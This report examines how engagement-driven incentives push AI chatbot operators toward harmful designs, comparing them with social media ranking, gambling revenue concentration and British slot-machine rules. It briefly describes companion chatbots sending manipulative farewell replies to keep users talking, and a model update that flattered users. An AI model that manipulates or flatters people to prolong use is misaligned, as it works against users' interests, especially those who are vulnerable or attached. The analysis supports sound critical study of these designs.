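# When deployment incentives push AI products toward exploitable or harmful designs

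## How the pursuit of engagement leads to harmful products

Companies that run AI chatbots, like those that run social networks, games and betting apps, usually earn more when people use their products more. Engagement is the industry's term for how often, how long and how intensively people use a product. The company that offers a product to users is its operator, so an AI lab is an operator when it runs its own app, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Much of what raises engagement is good for everyone, since people return to a chatbot that answers quickly and correctly. But some features raise engagement by exploiting people's weaknesses, and some give outsiders a means of abuse. An operator that looks only at usage figures can rarely tell which of these it has built.

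### Exploitative and exploitable design

Exploitative design makes money from users' weaknesses, against their considered interests. For example, when a user types goodbye to a companion chatbot, one that people use as a friend, partner or confidant, the bot might answer, "Before you go, I want to say one more thing..." *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) documents messages of this kind and tests whether they keep people talking. The suspected mechanism is curiosity, because the reply hints at something without revealing it. The user had already decided to leave, but the operator gains if they stay. Exploitative designs often use dark patterns, which are interfaces that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, but flattery can also exploit users without any trick in the interface.

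An exploitable design lets users or outsiders use a feature against other people or the operator. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a clear case that Facebook found in 2019. Many of the most popular American pages for African American, Christian and Native American audiences had administrators outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia. Their main tactic was to repost content that had already drawn high engagement elsewhere. Facebook had built its ranking to find what people respond to, and these administrators used it to gain an audience under a false identity. Report buttons are also exploitable, since users sometimes report posts just to push them down the ranking.

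A product can be both exploitable and harmful, and one fault can contribute to the other. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) presents a mathematical model of a platform that ranks content by engagement, where creators compete for the top places. When all users are alike, creators add tricks to game the ranking until users get no benefit from the platform, and a random selection of content would serve them at least as well. With two kinds of user, ranking by engagement can serve users better or worse than random selection.

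Neither term covers a product that is merely popular. If people would still choose it after calm reflection, knowing what it does to them, heavy use is not a fault. Accidental harm is also a separate case. A chatbot that gives a wrong drug dose because of a gap in its training does harm, but the operator earns nothing from the error and loses nothing by fixing it. If stopping a harm would reduce revenue, the design is probably exploitative. An accident can become exploitative if the operator learns that the fault raises usage and leaves it in place. Lawmakers have only begun to make these distinctions. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) observe in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that "addictive design" entered the operative provisions of an EU legislative text for the first time in two proposals from the autumn of 2026.

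### What companies measure, and who decides

The most common measure of engagement is daily active users, the number of people who open the product on a given day. Retention is the share of users who return after a set period, such as a day or a week. Session length is how long a visit lasts. Ratings are the stars or thumbs that users give, which for chatbots often apply to a single answer. Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a workshop with people from seven large platforms, group daily users with retention because both reflect an active choice to use the product. They treat clicks, likes and watch time separately. Someone still scrolling an hour after opening an app may not have chosen to stay that long.

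Operators run A/B tests to find out whether a change raises these numbers. They give random groups of users different versions and compare the results. Because the groups are random, a large enough difference in retention can be attributed to the version. Tests that inform a launch typically run for one to two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Teams also have goals over six to twelve months, which companies check against a holdout group that never received the new features.

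In a typical company, a product manager proposes the launch, engineers and analysts supply the test results, and safety, legal and policy staff give their views. The head of the product usually settles disagreements. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation drawing on more than 40 current and former employees, describes such a process at OpenAI. Engineers made many candidate versions of a model, kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and tried those on users in A/B tests. A team responsible for the chatbot's tone then gave its opinion, which the company called a "vibe check", but an opinion about tone carries less weight in a meeting than a percentage from an A/B test.

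### How the incentive works, step by step

Revenue from an AI product depends on use, most directly when the operator sells advertising, because more conversations give it more places to show an advertisement. OpenAI sells advertising that helps fund ChatGPT's free tier, and in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) the company reported sales at a pace of $1 billion a year, less than 200 days after launch. By early December 2026, after the Cyber Monday shopping peak, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the pace at $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holidays, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Subscription revenue depends less closely on use. People who stop opening the app cancel, but those who use it all day pay the same flat fee and cost more to serve.

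Operators can also count yesterday's users by morning, whereas harm develops slowly and is hard to detect in the data. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically shift broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ) after one to six months. They add that such null results do not prove the platforms harmless. For companion chatbots, *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users over time and linked sustained use to lower later well-being, with indirect effects of only −0.02 to −0.03. Companies have also often not looked for harm. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) argues that AI companies rarely define addiction in measurable terms or monitor it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the spring of 2025, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations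 for signs of psychological distress.

Managers then judge teams on the numbers available. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo whose goals included 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Staff could weigh such a goal against a harm metric if the company had one, that is, a measure of damage to users that it tracks alongside commercial measures and that can stop a launch. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) notes that when OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it had no such metric for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests.

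Versions that raise the measure survive, and the next round of tests starts from them. Two cases in Cunningham and colleagues' paper show how a short test can pick the wrong one:

- Facebook removed several quality checks, including those against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group. After a month the group was seeing about 0.4% more posts. After two years its activity was lower than other users'.
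- YouTube pushed "trashy" videos down its ranking. Watch time had fallen 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and passed that of the comparison group.

A two-week test would probably have favoured clickbait both times, against the companies' own long-run interest as well as their users'.

Last, the harm falls on a minority of users and mostly does not appear in the operator's accounts. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures do not establish that the chatbot caused the difficulties, but an average can easily hide a group of that size. Suppose a new version lowers the well-being of 0.15% of users by a full standard deviation and does not affect anyone else. The average falls by 0.0015 standard deviations.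 By the usual statistical conventions (5% significance, 80% power), an A/B test would need survey answers from about 7 million people in each group to detect that change, compared with about 6,300 for an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. A measure focused on the people at risk can detect such harm far more easily. This fits the experience of one platform at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop, which could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers but could hardly change general well-being.

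The harm from a lost night's sleep or a breakdown falls on the user, the family and the health service. Regulators have started to put a monetary value on some of this harm. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), the European Commission's impact assessment for its proposed Digital Fairness Act estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, including lost time. The estimate covers a broad package of consumer rules, so we can infer little from it about AI products in particular.

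### Why nobody need intend the harm

These steps don't require a bad motive. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that even an operator who cares only about users' happiness, not profit, can harm them by inferring what they want from what they do. In the paper's example, a party host sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would have welcomed the refill.

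Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item (a post or a video), there is a chance *q* that the user still really wants more. There is also a chance *p* that the item hooks the impulsive side, so that the user takes the next one without deciding to. Each item is worth *v* while the user still wants it, and the time it takes would have been worth *W* elsewhere. On average:

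- items per session = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- net benefit to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Putting in *v* = 3 and *W* = 1 gives the following.

| Version | *p* | *q* | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| More that users really want | 0 | 0.83 | 6 | 12 |
| More pull on impulse | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |

Both changes triple session length, but one also triples the user's benefit while the other reduces it to zero. An operator who measures only session length cannot tell them apart. If *p* rises any further, the user gives up the product, so the operator sees engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when an operator can vary only *p*, the setting with the highest engagement always leaves the user with zero benefit.

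The model describes feeds, where the next item appears automatically. Chatbot users have to write something before they get another reply, which gives them a natural stopping point. Ending a reply with a question weakens that stopping point. People interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) had noticed this, and one said that "every chat ends with a series of questions".

### The case for engagement as a sign of value

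OpenAI gives the opposing view in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company writes that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it believes they come back to what is useful. Kleinberg and colleagues' model lends this some support. In the model, a user's reflective side decides whether to open the product, so returning is better evidence of value than a long session. They also prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising users' benefit if nothing on offer appeals strongly to impulse and everything has roughly equal value. In simulations for *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024), a platform that gave weight to the distant future could serve users much better while losing almost no engagement.

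Adults choose to eat chips and watch bad television, and few want a software company to stop them. Some OpenAI employees made this argument in 2020, when the company debated whether to let Replika, a companion app, keep using its technology. The argument is strong when people know what they are choosing, but it weakens when a product takes advantage of a habit they have not noticed.

Concern for their reputation also restrains companies to some extent. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update within days, after users ridiculed its flattery. But public criticism works best against faults that many people notice and dislike at once. Harm in one private conversation among a thousand causes no outcry. Complaints can also push companies toward harmful designs. When OpenAI introduced a less validating model that August, some users said they felt as if they had lost a friend.

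### Telling useful return from compulsive return

Habit weakens the case for judging a product by whether people return to it. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) ran a randomised experiment on smartphone and social media use. They paid some people to cut down for a while, and those people continued to use social media less after the payments ended, which suggests that past use had been driving present use. Use also fell substantially when people could set limits on their own future screen time. People with full control of their use would have had little reason to want limits. The policy brief on this work, also called *Digital addiction*, attributes about one third of social media use to addiction, based on roughly 2,000 American adults in 2020. Other factors explain the remaining two thirds, and addiction may account for a smaller share of use for a chatbot that people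 open to finish a task than for a social feed.

An operator can run similar checks on its own product. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several:

- Ask people how much time they wanted to spend, and compare it with the time they did spend.
- Survey them after sessions of different lengths. Satisfaction that rises at first and then falls suggests a valuable product with too strong a pull.
- Insert a break. People who still want the product will carry on, and people whom impulse was holding will tend to leave.
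- Watch the number of users along with the length of sessions. Longer sessions among fewer people are a bad sign.

OpenAI began showing break reminders in August 2025, so it should hold data for the third check.

Heavy use alone is weak evidence of whether a chatbot helps or harms its users. In a study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that more intense use in general was associated with higher well-being, while use for companionship was associated with lower well-being. Unhappy people may turn to chatbots more, so these comparisons cannot show whether use affects well-being or the reverse. They do suggest that operators should separate users by purpose before drawing conclusions from hours of use.

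### Why gambling and retail trading, and in what order to decide

AI products have a short history, and outsiders see little of their operators' data. Gambling and retail trading (ordinary customers buying and selling investments) have much longer histories. Their regulators can demand company data, and some of their design rules have been in force long enough for researchers to test the effects. Any conclusion drawn from the comparison is limited, because a gambler loses money, which is also the operator's income, while a chatbot user may lose time, sleep or judgement, which don't appear in financial records.

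Someone deciding on a feature can take the questions in this order:

1. Which users does the revenue come from?
2. Does the feature resemble those that slot-machine rules restrict?
3. Do personalised offers single out the people who are losing most?
4. Do notifications, rewards and other prompts push people to act when they otherwise would not?
5. Which signals train the model and choose between its versions?
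6. Do companionship, memory or adult content add risks of their own?
7. Can outsiders turn the feature against someone?
8. Who can stop the launch, and will that decision hold when a competitor ships first?
9. What could the design cost in court or before a regulator?

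## Finding out which users the revenue comes from

An operator can estimate how much of its revenue comes from users harmed by its product, using data it already has and one survey. It can rank users by the revenue each brought in over a year, and again by how much they used the product. It can then ask a sample from every part of the rankings about harm, such as debt, lost sleep or failed attempts to cut down, and add up the revenue from those who report it. If these users supply a large share of revenue, a feature that raises revenue will probably do so partly by harming them, and anyone inside the company who objects will be asking it to give up a lot of money.

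### A worked example

A hypothetical betting company has 10,000 customers. A survey finds harm among 1% of its light spenders, 10% of the middle group and 30% of the heaviest spenders.

| Customers | Monthly loss each | Monthly revenue | Share of revenue | Customers reporting harm | Revenue from them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,500 | £20 | £190,000 | 34% | 95 | £1,900 |
| 400 | £300 | £120,000 | 21% | 40 | £12,000 |
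| 100 | £2,500 | £250,000 | 45% | 30 | £75,000 |
| **10,000** | | **£560,000** | **100%** | **165** | **£88,900** |

The top 1% of customers, 100 people, supply about 45% of revenue. If the company capped everyone's losses at £500 a month, it would lose £2,000 from each of those 100 people, or £200,000 in total. That is about 36% of its revenue, and the manager who proposed the cap would have to justify the loss to the board.

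However, most of the £200,000 comes from people who reported no harm. The 165 who did report harm supply about 16%. Capping only the 30 of them in the top group would cost about 11% of revenue, though the company would first have to identify them. A cap on the top group would not help the 95 people who lose only £20 a month on this site and may be losing far more on others.

### British account records

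Real betting companies look a lot like this one. The best public evidence comes from NatCen's *Patterns of Play*, which the British research institute ran with the University of Liverpool for the charity GambleAware. Seven operators supplied records for the year to June 2019. Forrest and McHale (2022) explain in *Patterns of Play Technical Report 2* that the researchers, not the companies, picked the accounts. They aimed for 20,000 from each operator, oversampled frequent gamblers to have enough to study, and then weighted the results to correct for this. The final sample of 139,152 accounts represents 10.23 million accounts.

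In *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, Forrest and McHale (2024) ranked online gambling accounts by total amount staked and calculated how much of the operators' net revenue came from the highest-ranked accounts.

| Product | From the top 1% | From the top 5% | From the top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All online gambling | 37% | 67% | 89% |
| Sports betting | 35% | 65% | 88% |
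| Bingo | 34% | 61% | 83% |
| Slots | 41% | 70% | 90% |
| Virtual casino | 60% | 82% | 94% |

The bottom half of customers supplied 0.51% of revenue. Ordinary businesses also depend on their best customers, but less. Forrest and McHale cite research on 339 American companies in which the top 20% of customers supplied 67% of sales on average.

A customer could enter the top 20% of gamblers by staking £1,389 over the year and losing about £100. Gamblers win back most of what they stake, and operators kept only 8.7% of stakes in betting and 4.2% in gaming (slots, casino games and bingo). Customers in the top 1% each staked more than £70,000 and typically lost a few thousand pounds, at a time when the median UK household had a disposable income of £29,400.

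Anyone repeating this exercise has to decide how to rank the customers, because gamblers sometimes win. Suppose one customer loses £100, another loses £50 and a third wins £100. The operator has made £50, so the customer who lost £100 supplied 200% of its revenue. Forrest and McHale ranked customers by stakes to avoid such results. The choice of ranking probably explains why people quote 86% for the top 5% of betting accounts from the same project, while the 2024 paper gives 67%.

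The measured concentration of revenue also depends on the length of the period. At an online casino in British Columbia, the top 20% supplied about 80% of revenue in any single month but 91.8% over a year. One month's records don't show whether a person gambles heavily all year or just had one expensive weekend. An AI company that looks only at a monthly dashboard could misjudge its heaviest users in the same way.

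### American card records

*Online Gambling Policy Effects on Tax Revenue and Irresponsible Gambling* (Taylor, McCarthy and Wilbur, 2024) tracks the card payments of 717,724 Americans who paid or were paid by a gambling company between 2019 and 2023. About half of the operators' net revenue came from the 3% of customers who lost most. Fewer than 5% came out ahead, but their combined winnings exceeded $100 million, and the next 80% of customers lost only slightly more than that. The study ranks customers by losses, so its figures aren't exactly comparable with the British ones.

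The American records have the advantage of including income for about a third of the panel. Of these people, 43% lost an average of more than 1% of their income in the months when they gambled, and 5.3% lost more than 10%. A Canadian public health guideline advises people to stop at 1%. Taylor and colleagues also compared states that legalised online gambling with states that did not. The rise in the share of people losing at least 10% of their income was about five times as large in the lowest-income third as in the highest.

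The card data exclude cash, don't distinguish sports bets from casino games at companies that sell both, and don't measure gambling problems. A gambler who loses 10% of a large income may be fine. Still, an AI operator could similarly measure use relative to a person's resources. For a chatbot, that might mean hours as a share of the user's waking day.

### How much comes from people in trouble

To link spending to harm, someone has to survey the customers. The systematic review *Gambling consumption and harm* describes a Finnish survey in which problem gamblers made up 2.8% of the sample and 18.8% of spending. Half of all spending came from the top 4.2% of gamblers, but only 29% of those heavy spenders were problem gamblers. Just over half of the problem gamblers were outside the heavy-spending group.

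Surveys are also unreliable because people remember their gambling badly. Forrest and McHale mention a study in which researchers asked 514 customers of an Australian betting site how much they had won or lost in the past 30 days. Only 4.1% came within 10% of the true figure. It is better to take spending from the company's records and measure harm by surveying the same people. NatCen did this in the last stage of its project and found that customers who had spent more in 2018–19 were more likely to be problem gamblers in 2020–21. The Gambling Commission, the regulator for Great Britain, looked at debt instead. It reported in a July 2026 letter, summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Acting Chief Executive of the Gambling Commission* (2026), that high-spending customers were two to five times more likely to show signs of debt management.

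Heavy spending makes harm more likely but doesn't prove it. Forrest and McHale cite Australian research in which only 7% to 12% of the gamblers who exceeded suggested safe limits experienced harm. They also point out that if 1,000 customers each spend £200 a week, revenue is spread evenly, but many of those customers may still be in trouble. A company therefore can't rule out harm by showing that no small group dominates its revenue.

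British politicians and the industry have been arguing over these figures all year. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (2026), a follow-up report published in September, concluded that the industry relies heavily on a small proportion of higher-spending customers and profits disproportionately from deprived areas. It recommended a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising, which the government rejected in November (Tupikova, 2026, *UK Government Rejects Lords Call for a Gambling Ad Ban*). NatCen's account data support the point about deprivation, at least for gaming, where the most deprived fifth of areas supplied 25.2% of revenue and the least deprived fifth 15.0%. But some people in deprived areas are rich, so these percentages don't show how much of the revenue came from poor people.

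The gambling industry mostly accepts that a few customers supply most of its revenue. Vaughan Lewis, a consultant to the industry's trade body, told peers this in June, according to the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026). But he added that anyone who spends about £100 a month is in the top 5% of customers, and he denied that companies use customers up and replace them. In *Supplementary Written Evidence from Dan Waugh, Partner at Regulus Partners (GAM0012)*, Waugh puts the top 5% threshold for betting accounts at £83 a month and asks why that should worry anyone.

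Users just above the threshold for the top 5% supply little of the revenue. In the British data, the top 1% alone supply more than half of the revenue from the top 5%.

Waugh, who used to work for a casino and bingo company, is more convincing on the claim that 60% of industry profits come from the 5% of people who have gambling problems or are at risk of them. Waugh traces the claim to a think tank's 2018 report, and calculates that the underlying data suggest about 55% of online stakes came from the 26% of online gamblers who showed any sign of risk. The figure was 60% because the original calculation used too high a rate of problem gambling among online gamblers (5.1% instead of 3.3%). The think tank also presented the stakes as profits, and replaced the 26% with the share of the whole population, including people who never gamble, that was at risk. Analysts could easily make the same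 mistake with a chatbot, because one may count weekly users, another subscribers and a third messages.

The two sides also disagree about how many people gambling harms. The committee puts the number of adult problem gamblers at 1.0 to 1.5 million, while Waugh prefers a health survey's estimate of about 350,000. *Industry challenges evidence behind Lords' bid for gambling ad ban* (Bjoerck, 2026) covers the industry's objections to the committee's choice of survey.

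### VIP schemes

Betting companies know which customers spend the most, and many run VIP schemes that give them bonuses, gifts, hospitality and preferential service. Some also profile individual bettors to target offers more precisely. In January 2020, a freedom of information request by the Guardian revealed figures that the Gambling Commission had collected from nine operators. VIPs were 2% to 5% of customers and made 48% to 83% of deposits, according to Racing Post's *Being a VIP should be decided by customers*. Deposits overstate what a company earns because customers can withdraw them.

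Racing Post's *Bookmakers could face ban on VIP status for big-spending customers* reported that the Commission also estimated that about 3,760 of some 47,000 VIPs were likely to be problem gamblers. That is 8%, compared with roughly 3% of online gamblers in the health surveys of the time that Waugh cites. An industry commentary in SBC News (2020) correctly objected that the figures did not show that VIP status increases the risk of harm. Companies invite people who already gamble heavily, which could explain the higher rate. The Commission's enforcement record looks worse for the schemes, which were a factor in seven of ten penalties relating to problem gambling, according to Alliance News, citing the Guardian.

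Since October 2020, operators have had to check that customers can afford their gambling before making them VIPs, according to Racing Post's *Gambling Commission issues final warning to industry over VIP schemes*. The trade body's own code bars under-25s and forbids rewards based on losses. In a statement on PoliticsHome, the trade body said the code had cut VIP membership by 70%. The Gambling Commission's *High Value Customer and VIP scheme monitoring report*, which uses data from 2024, found that the schemes had become no more common since 2021, that membership had held steady, and that every scheme had a senior executive accountable for it. The schemes were also less often a contributing factor in the Commission's cases.

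That is decent evidence that regulation changed what companies do, but a count of schemes and members can't show whether the former VIPs now lose less money.

### How AI companies earn their money

A casino always gains when a customer loses more. Whether an AI company gains when a customer chats more depends on how it charges.

| How the operator charges | Effect of an extra hour of use on profit |
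|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Lowers it, since computing costs money and the fee stays the same |
| Advertising | Raises it, if the advertisements earn more than the computing costs |
| Fee per unit of use | Raises it, if the fee exceeds the cost |
| In-app purchases | Raises it when more use leads to more purchases, with no natural ceiling |

Heavy users of a flat-rate AI subscription can lose the company money, whereas casinos give gifts to their heaviest gamblers, who bring in more revenue. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because subscribers used it more than expected. Later that year Anthropic put weekly limits on its Claude subscribers after some of them ran its coding tool around the clock.

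Under advertising the gambling comparison becomes much closer. It resembles the position of trading apps that receive a payment for each customer order they pass on (payment for order flow), because there too each additional action by the user earns money. The main AI products differ a good deal on this point:

- **ChatGPT** earns from subscriptions, business customers, developers' usage fees and advertising. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements on the free tier and the cheap Go plan, and keep its more expensive plans free of them. It promised that advertisers would not influence answers and that it would not optimise for time spent.
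- **Claude** earns from subscriptions, businesses and developers. In February 2026 Anthropic pledged to keep it free of advertising, and said it would be open about its reasons if it ever changed course.
- **Gemini** brings Google subscriptions and usage fees. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that there were no plans for advertisements in the Gemini app, which is a weaker commitment than a pledge. Google already sold advertising around AI answers in its search engine.
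- **Grok** earns from subscriptions, some of them through the social network X. Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that X would place advertisements in Grok's answers.
- **Meta AI** is free to use. Since December 2025 Meta has used people's conversations with it, in most countries, to choose the advertisements and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram. A conversation can therefore earn money later, on a different screen.
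- **Companion apps** such as Replika and Character.AI sell subscriptions. Character.AI also shows advertisements to people who don't pay, and Replika sells extras for the user's companion.

Anyone judging a feature should look at which plan it will run on. A reminder to come back and chat earns OpenAI money when it goes to a free user who sees advertisements, but costs it money when it goes to a heavy subscriber on an expensive plan. OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent helps, but outsiders can't easily check it, and more conversations bring in more advertising revenue whether or not anyone set out to increase them.

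### Growth targets under a flat fee

A flat fee removes the reward for long sessions, but an operator can still want people to come back every day, since regular users seldom cancel. Free users who use the product regularly are also more likely to subscribe. OpenAI's goal in late 2025 of 5% more daily users included both free and paying users.

Investors strengthen this incentive. Suppose they value a company at 20 times its annual revenue. A subscriber who pays $240 a year then adds $4,800 to the company's value, even if that subscriber's computing costs $300 a year and the company loses $60. Managers and staff who own shares benefit from that increase. Investors may accept such losses for years, though not forever, if they expect computing to get cheaper or the company to earn advertising revenue later.

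This restores part of the incentive. It favours features that bring people back, such as notifications, memory and a personality that users grow fond of, much more than features that keep them talking late into the night. For a companion app, even that distinction is small, because people come back out of attachment.

### What heavy users of ChatGPT have in common

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published two linked studies in 2025. For the first, OpenAI used software to look for emotional content in more than three million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, and very heavy users were more likely to report signs of dependence. This is the nearest thing in AI to the betting industry's ranked list, but it ranks people by use and emotion, not money.

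The second study was a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and also to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Voice seemed at first to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness and tended to reduce dependence. In every group, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and socialise less with others.

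The researchers assigned voice and topic at random, so they can draw causal conclusions about those, but not about the amount of use, which participants chose themselves. The trial also had no group that didn't use the chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT at all helps or harms. An operator could settle part of this by randomly offering some heavy users a payment to cut down, as Allcott and colleagues did with social media.

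### Applying the check to ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened attachment, which gives a rough idea of how many people are at risk. With 800 million weekly users, the second group came to about 1.2 million people. The signs appeared in only 0.01% and 0.03% of messages, respectively, since even people in difficulty send mostly ordinary messages. The estimates are based on signs in conversations, not diagnoses, and OpenAI warned that such rare events are hard to measure and that its numbers might change.

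To turn these figures into a share of revenue, an operator needs to know how much these users use the product. If the 0.15% with heightened attachment each send ten times as many messages as other users, and advertising revenue is proportional to messages, they would supply about 1.5% of that revenue. By comparison, the invented betting company got 16% of its revenue from customers who reported harm, and the Finnish problem gamblers accounted for 18.8% of spending. On these assumptions, OpenAI could protect its most attached users at very little cost, so failing to do so would be harder to excuse.

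The answer changes if harm includes the milder and more common problem of people using a chatbot more than they want to. If 5% of users did this and used it five times as much as the others, they would supply about 21% of advertising revenue, putting the operator in much the same position as a bookmaker. An operator should run the calculation with both definitions of harm, separately for each plan it sells, before estimating how much a protective measure would cost.

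## Checking features against what slot-machine rules have shown

Once an operator knows which users its revenue comes from, it can examine the features that keep them using the product. Britain's Gambling Commission has done this for online slots, games of chance that pay out when symbols on spinning reels line up. When the Commission announced its main package of rules (Gambling Commission, 2021), slots players spent an average of £67 a month, compared with £45 for betting on real events and £36 for casino games.

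The Gambling Commission judges a slot game one feature at a time. Under the general rule in its *Remote gambling and software technical standards (RTS)*, a product must not actively encourage customers to chase their losses, raise their stakes or carry on after they have indicated that they want to stop. The test is whether a feature "could reasonably be expected" to have that effect, so the Commission doesn't have to prove intent. One of its examples is offering a free game to a customer who has chosen to exit.

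### How the Commission judged autoplay

Autoplay let a player start up to 100 spins with one press. The Gambling Commission's *Online games design and reverse withdrawals* sets out the evidence for and against banning it. Only 29% of consultation respondents, and about 18% of operators, agreed with the ban. Operators argued that autoplay helped people control their spending, because players had to set a loss limit first. One operator's figures suggested that autoplay slowed play slightly. Several consumers worried that a ban would shut out people with disabilities.

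The Commission then gathered more evidence, including a survey of 190 people who had used autoplay.

| Effect of autoplay | Users who agreed |
|---|---|
| Played faster than intended | 58% |
| Spent more than intended | 45% |
| Found it easier to budget, by setting a maximum loss | 45% |
| Lost track of play | 42% |
| Played for longer than intended | 38% |
| Found it easier to take breaks | 35% |
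| Enjoyed gambling more | 34% |
| Gambled on something else at the same time | 34% |

It also received 33 responses through a forum run by GamCare, a charity for people harmed by gambling. Of the respondents, 60% thought autoplay had contributed to their harm or was one of its main causes. Company data were more favourable to autoplay. Stakes were slightly lower when people used it, and customers with higher risk scores used it for a smaller share of their spins, though sessions with autoplay lasted longer.

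The Commission banned autoplay on slots, though it accepted that it couldn't show cause and effect. A sizeable minority of users in a survey reported losing control, and autoplay would have let people get round a new speed limit by running several games at once. Companies could also offer loss limits and breaks without autoplay. This last argument is stronger than the survey, which relied on the memories of 190 people, and it also applies well to AI products. If a daily streak helps someone practise a language, a reminder they set themselves might do the same job.

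The gambling industry had earlier offered data showing no link between autoplay and harm, but it measured harm by whether customers had asked to be barred from gambling, and many people with a gambling problem never ask. An AI operator would make the same mistake if it measured harm by counting only the users who complain or delete their accounts.

### What each feature does to the player

Speed matters because every spin costs the player money on average. The expected loss per hour is the stake per spin, times the number of spins, times the hold, the share of all money staked that the operator keeps. Someone who plays without pause at 2.5 seconds a spin makes 1,440 spins an hour. In Forrest and McHale's records, operators kept 4.2% of stakes across online gaming. At that hold and £1 a spin, the player loses about £60 an hour on average. Doubling the length of each spin halves the expected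 loss.

Some games offered "turbo" or "quick spin" modes that shortened the wait for a result. A "slam stop" let the player halt the reels early by pressing a button, which also gave an illusion of control. The press didn't affect the result, which a random number generator determines when the player bets.

Slot machines can also present losses as wins. On many modern machines, a player bets on several lines across the reels at once, and any winning line sets off lights and music, even if it pays less than the total bet. *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2010) uses the design documents for a game called Lucky Larry's Lobstermania to analyse all 259,440,000 possible outcomes. In the paper's example of a disguised loss, a player bets $3.75, gets back $1.25 and hears the winning chimes. A player who bets on one line never sees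 a disguised loss. With 15 lines, 14.2% of spins are real wins and 18.4% are disguised losses, so more than half of the spins that set off the lights and music lose money.

Dixon and colleagues measured heart rate and finger sweat, a sign of arousal, while students without gambling problems played the machine. Among the 40 students with usable sweat readings, disguised losses were about as arousing as wins, and both were more arousing than ordinary losses. But heart rate slowed most after real wins. The students were novices playing with the researchers' money, so the experiment can't show that disguised losses cause gambling problems.

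Later experiments support the view that the celebration misleads people. *Losses disguised as wins in electronic gambling machines* describes a replication in which researchers randomly assigned 940 people to watch one of two short videos of simulated play. Modelling suggested that only a minority were immune to the effect. When Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour*, replaced the winning sounds with negative ones, players' pauses before the next spin became more like their pauses after a loss. A designer could therefore weaken the effect by changing the sound, without changing the odds.

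Some designers understood this. The anthropologist Natasha Schüll studied machine gambling in Las Vegas and interviewed the people who built the machines. Dixon and colleagues quote two of them. Randy Adams of Anchor Gaming described players who feel they are winning all the time while they put 25 in and win 15 back. Nathan Leland of Silicon Gaming said, "Positive reinforcement hides loss." These remarks don't prove that the companies added lines in order to hide losses.

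The evidence on near misses is more mixed. A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon. *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (Clark, Lawrence and colleagues, 2009) used a simple two-reel game with six symbols. The player chose the symbol on the left reel on some turns, and the computer chose it on others. The player won 50p if the right reel stopped on the same symbol, which happened on one turn in six. On two turns in six it stopped one place away.

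The 40 volunteers found near misses less pleasant than other losses but said they were more eager to keep playing after them. This held only when they had chosen the symbol themselves. They also showed an illusion of control, rating their chances of winning higher on those turns although the odds were identical. In a second group of 15, brain scans showed that near misses activated some of the same regions as wins.

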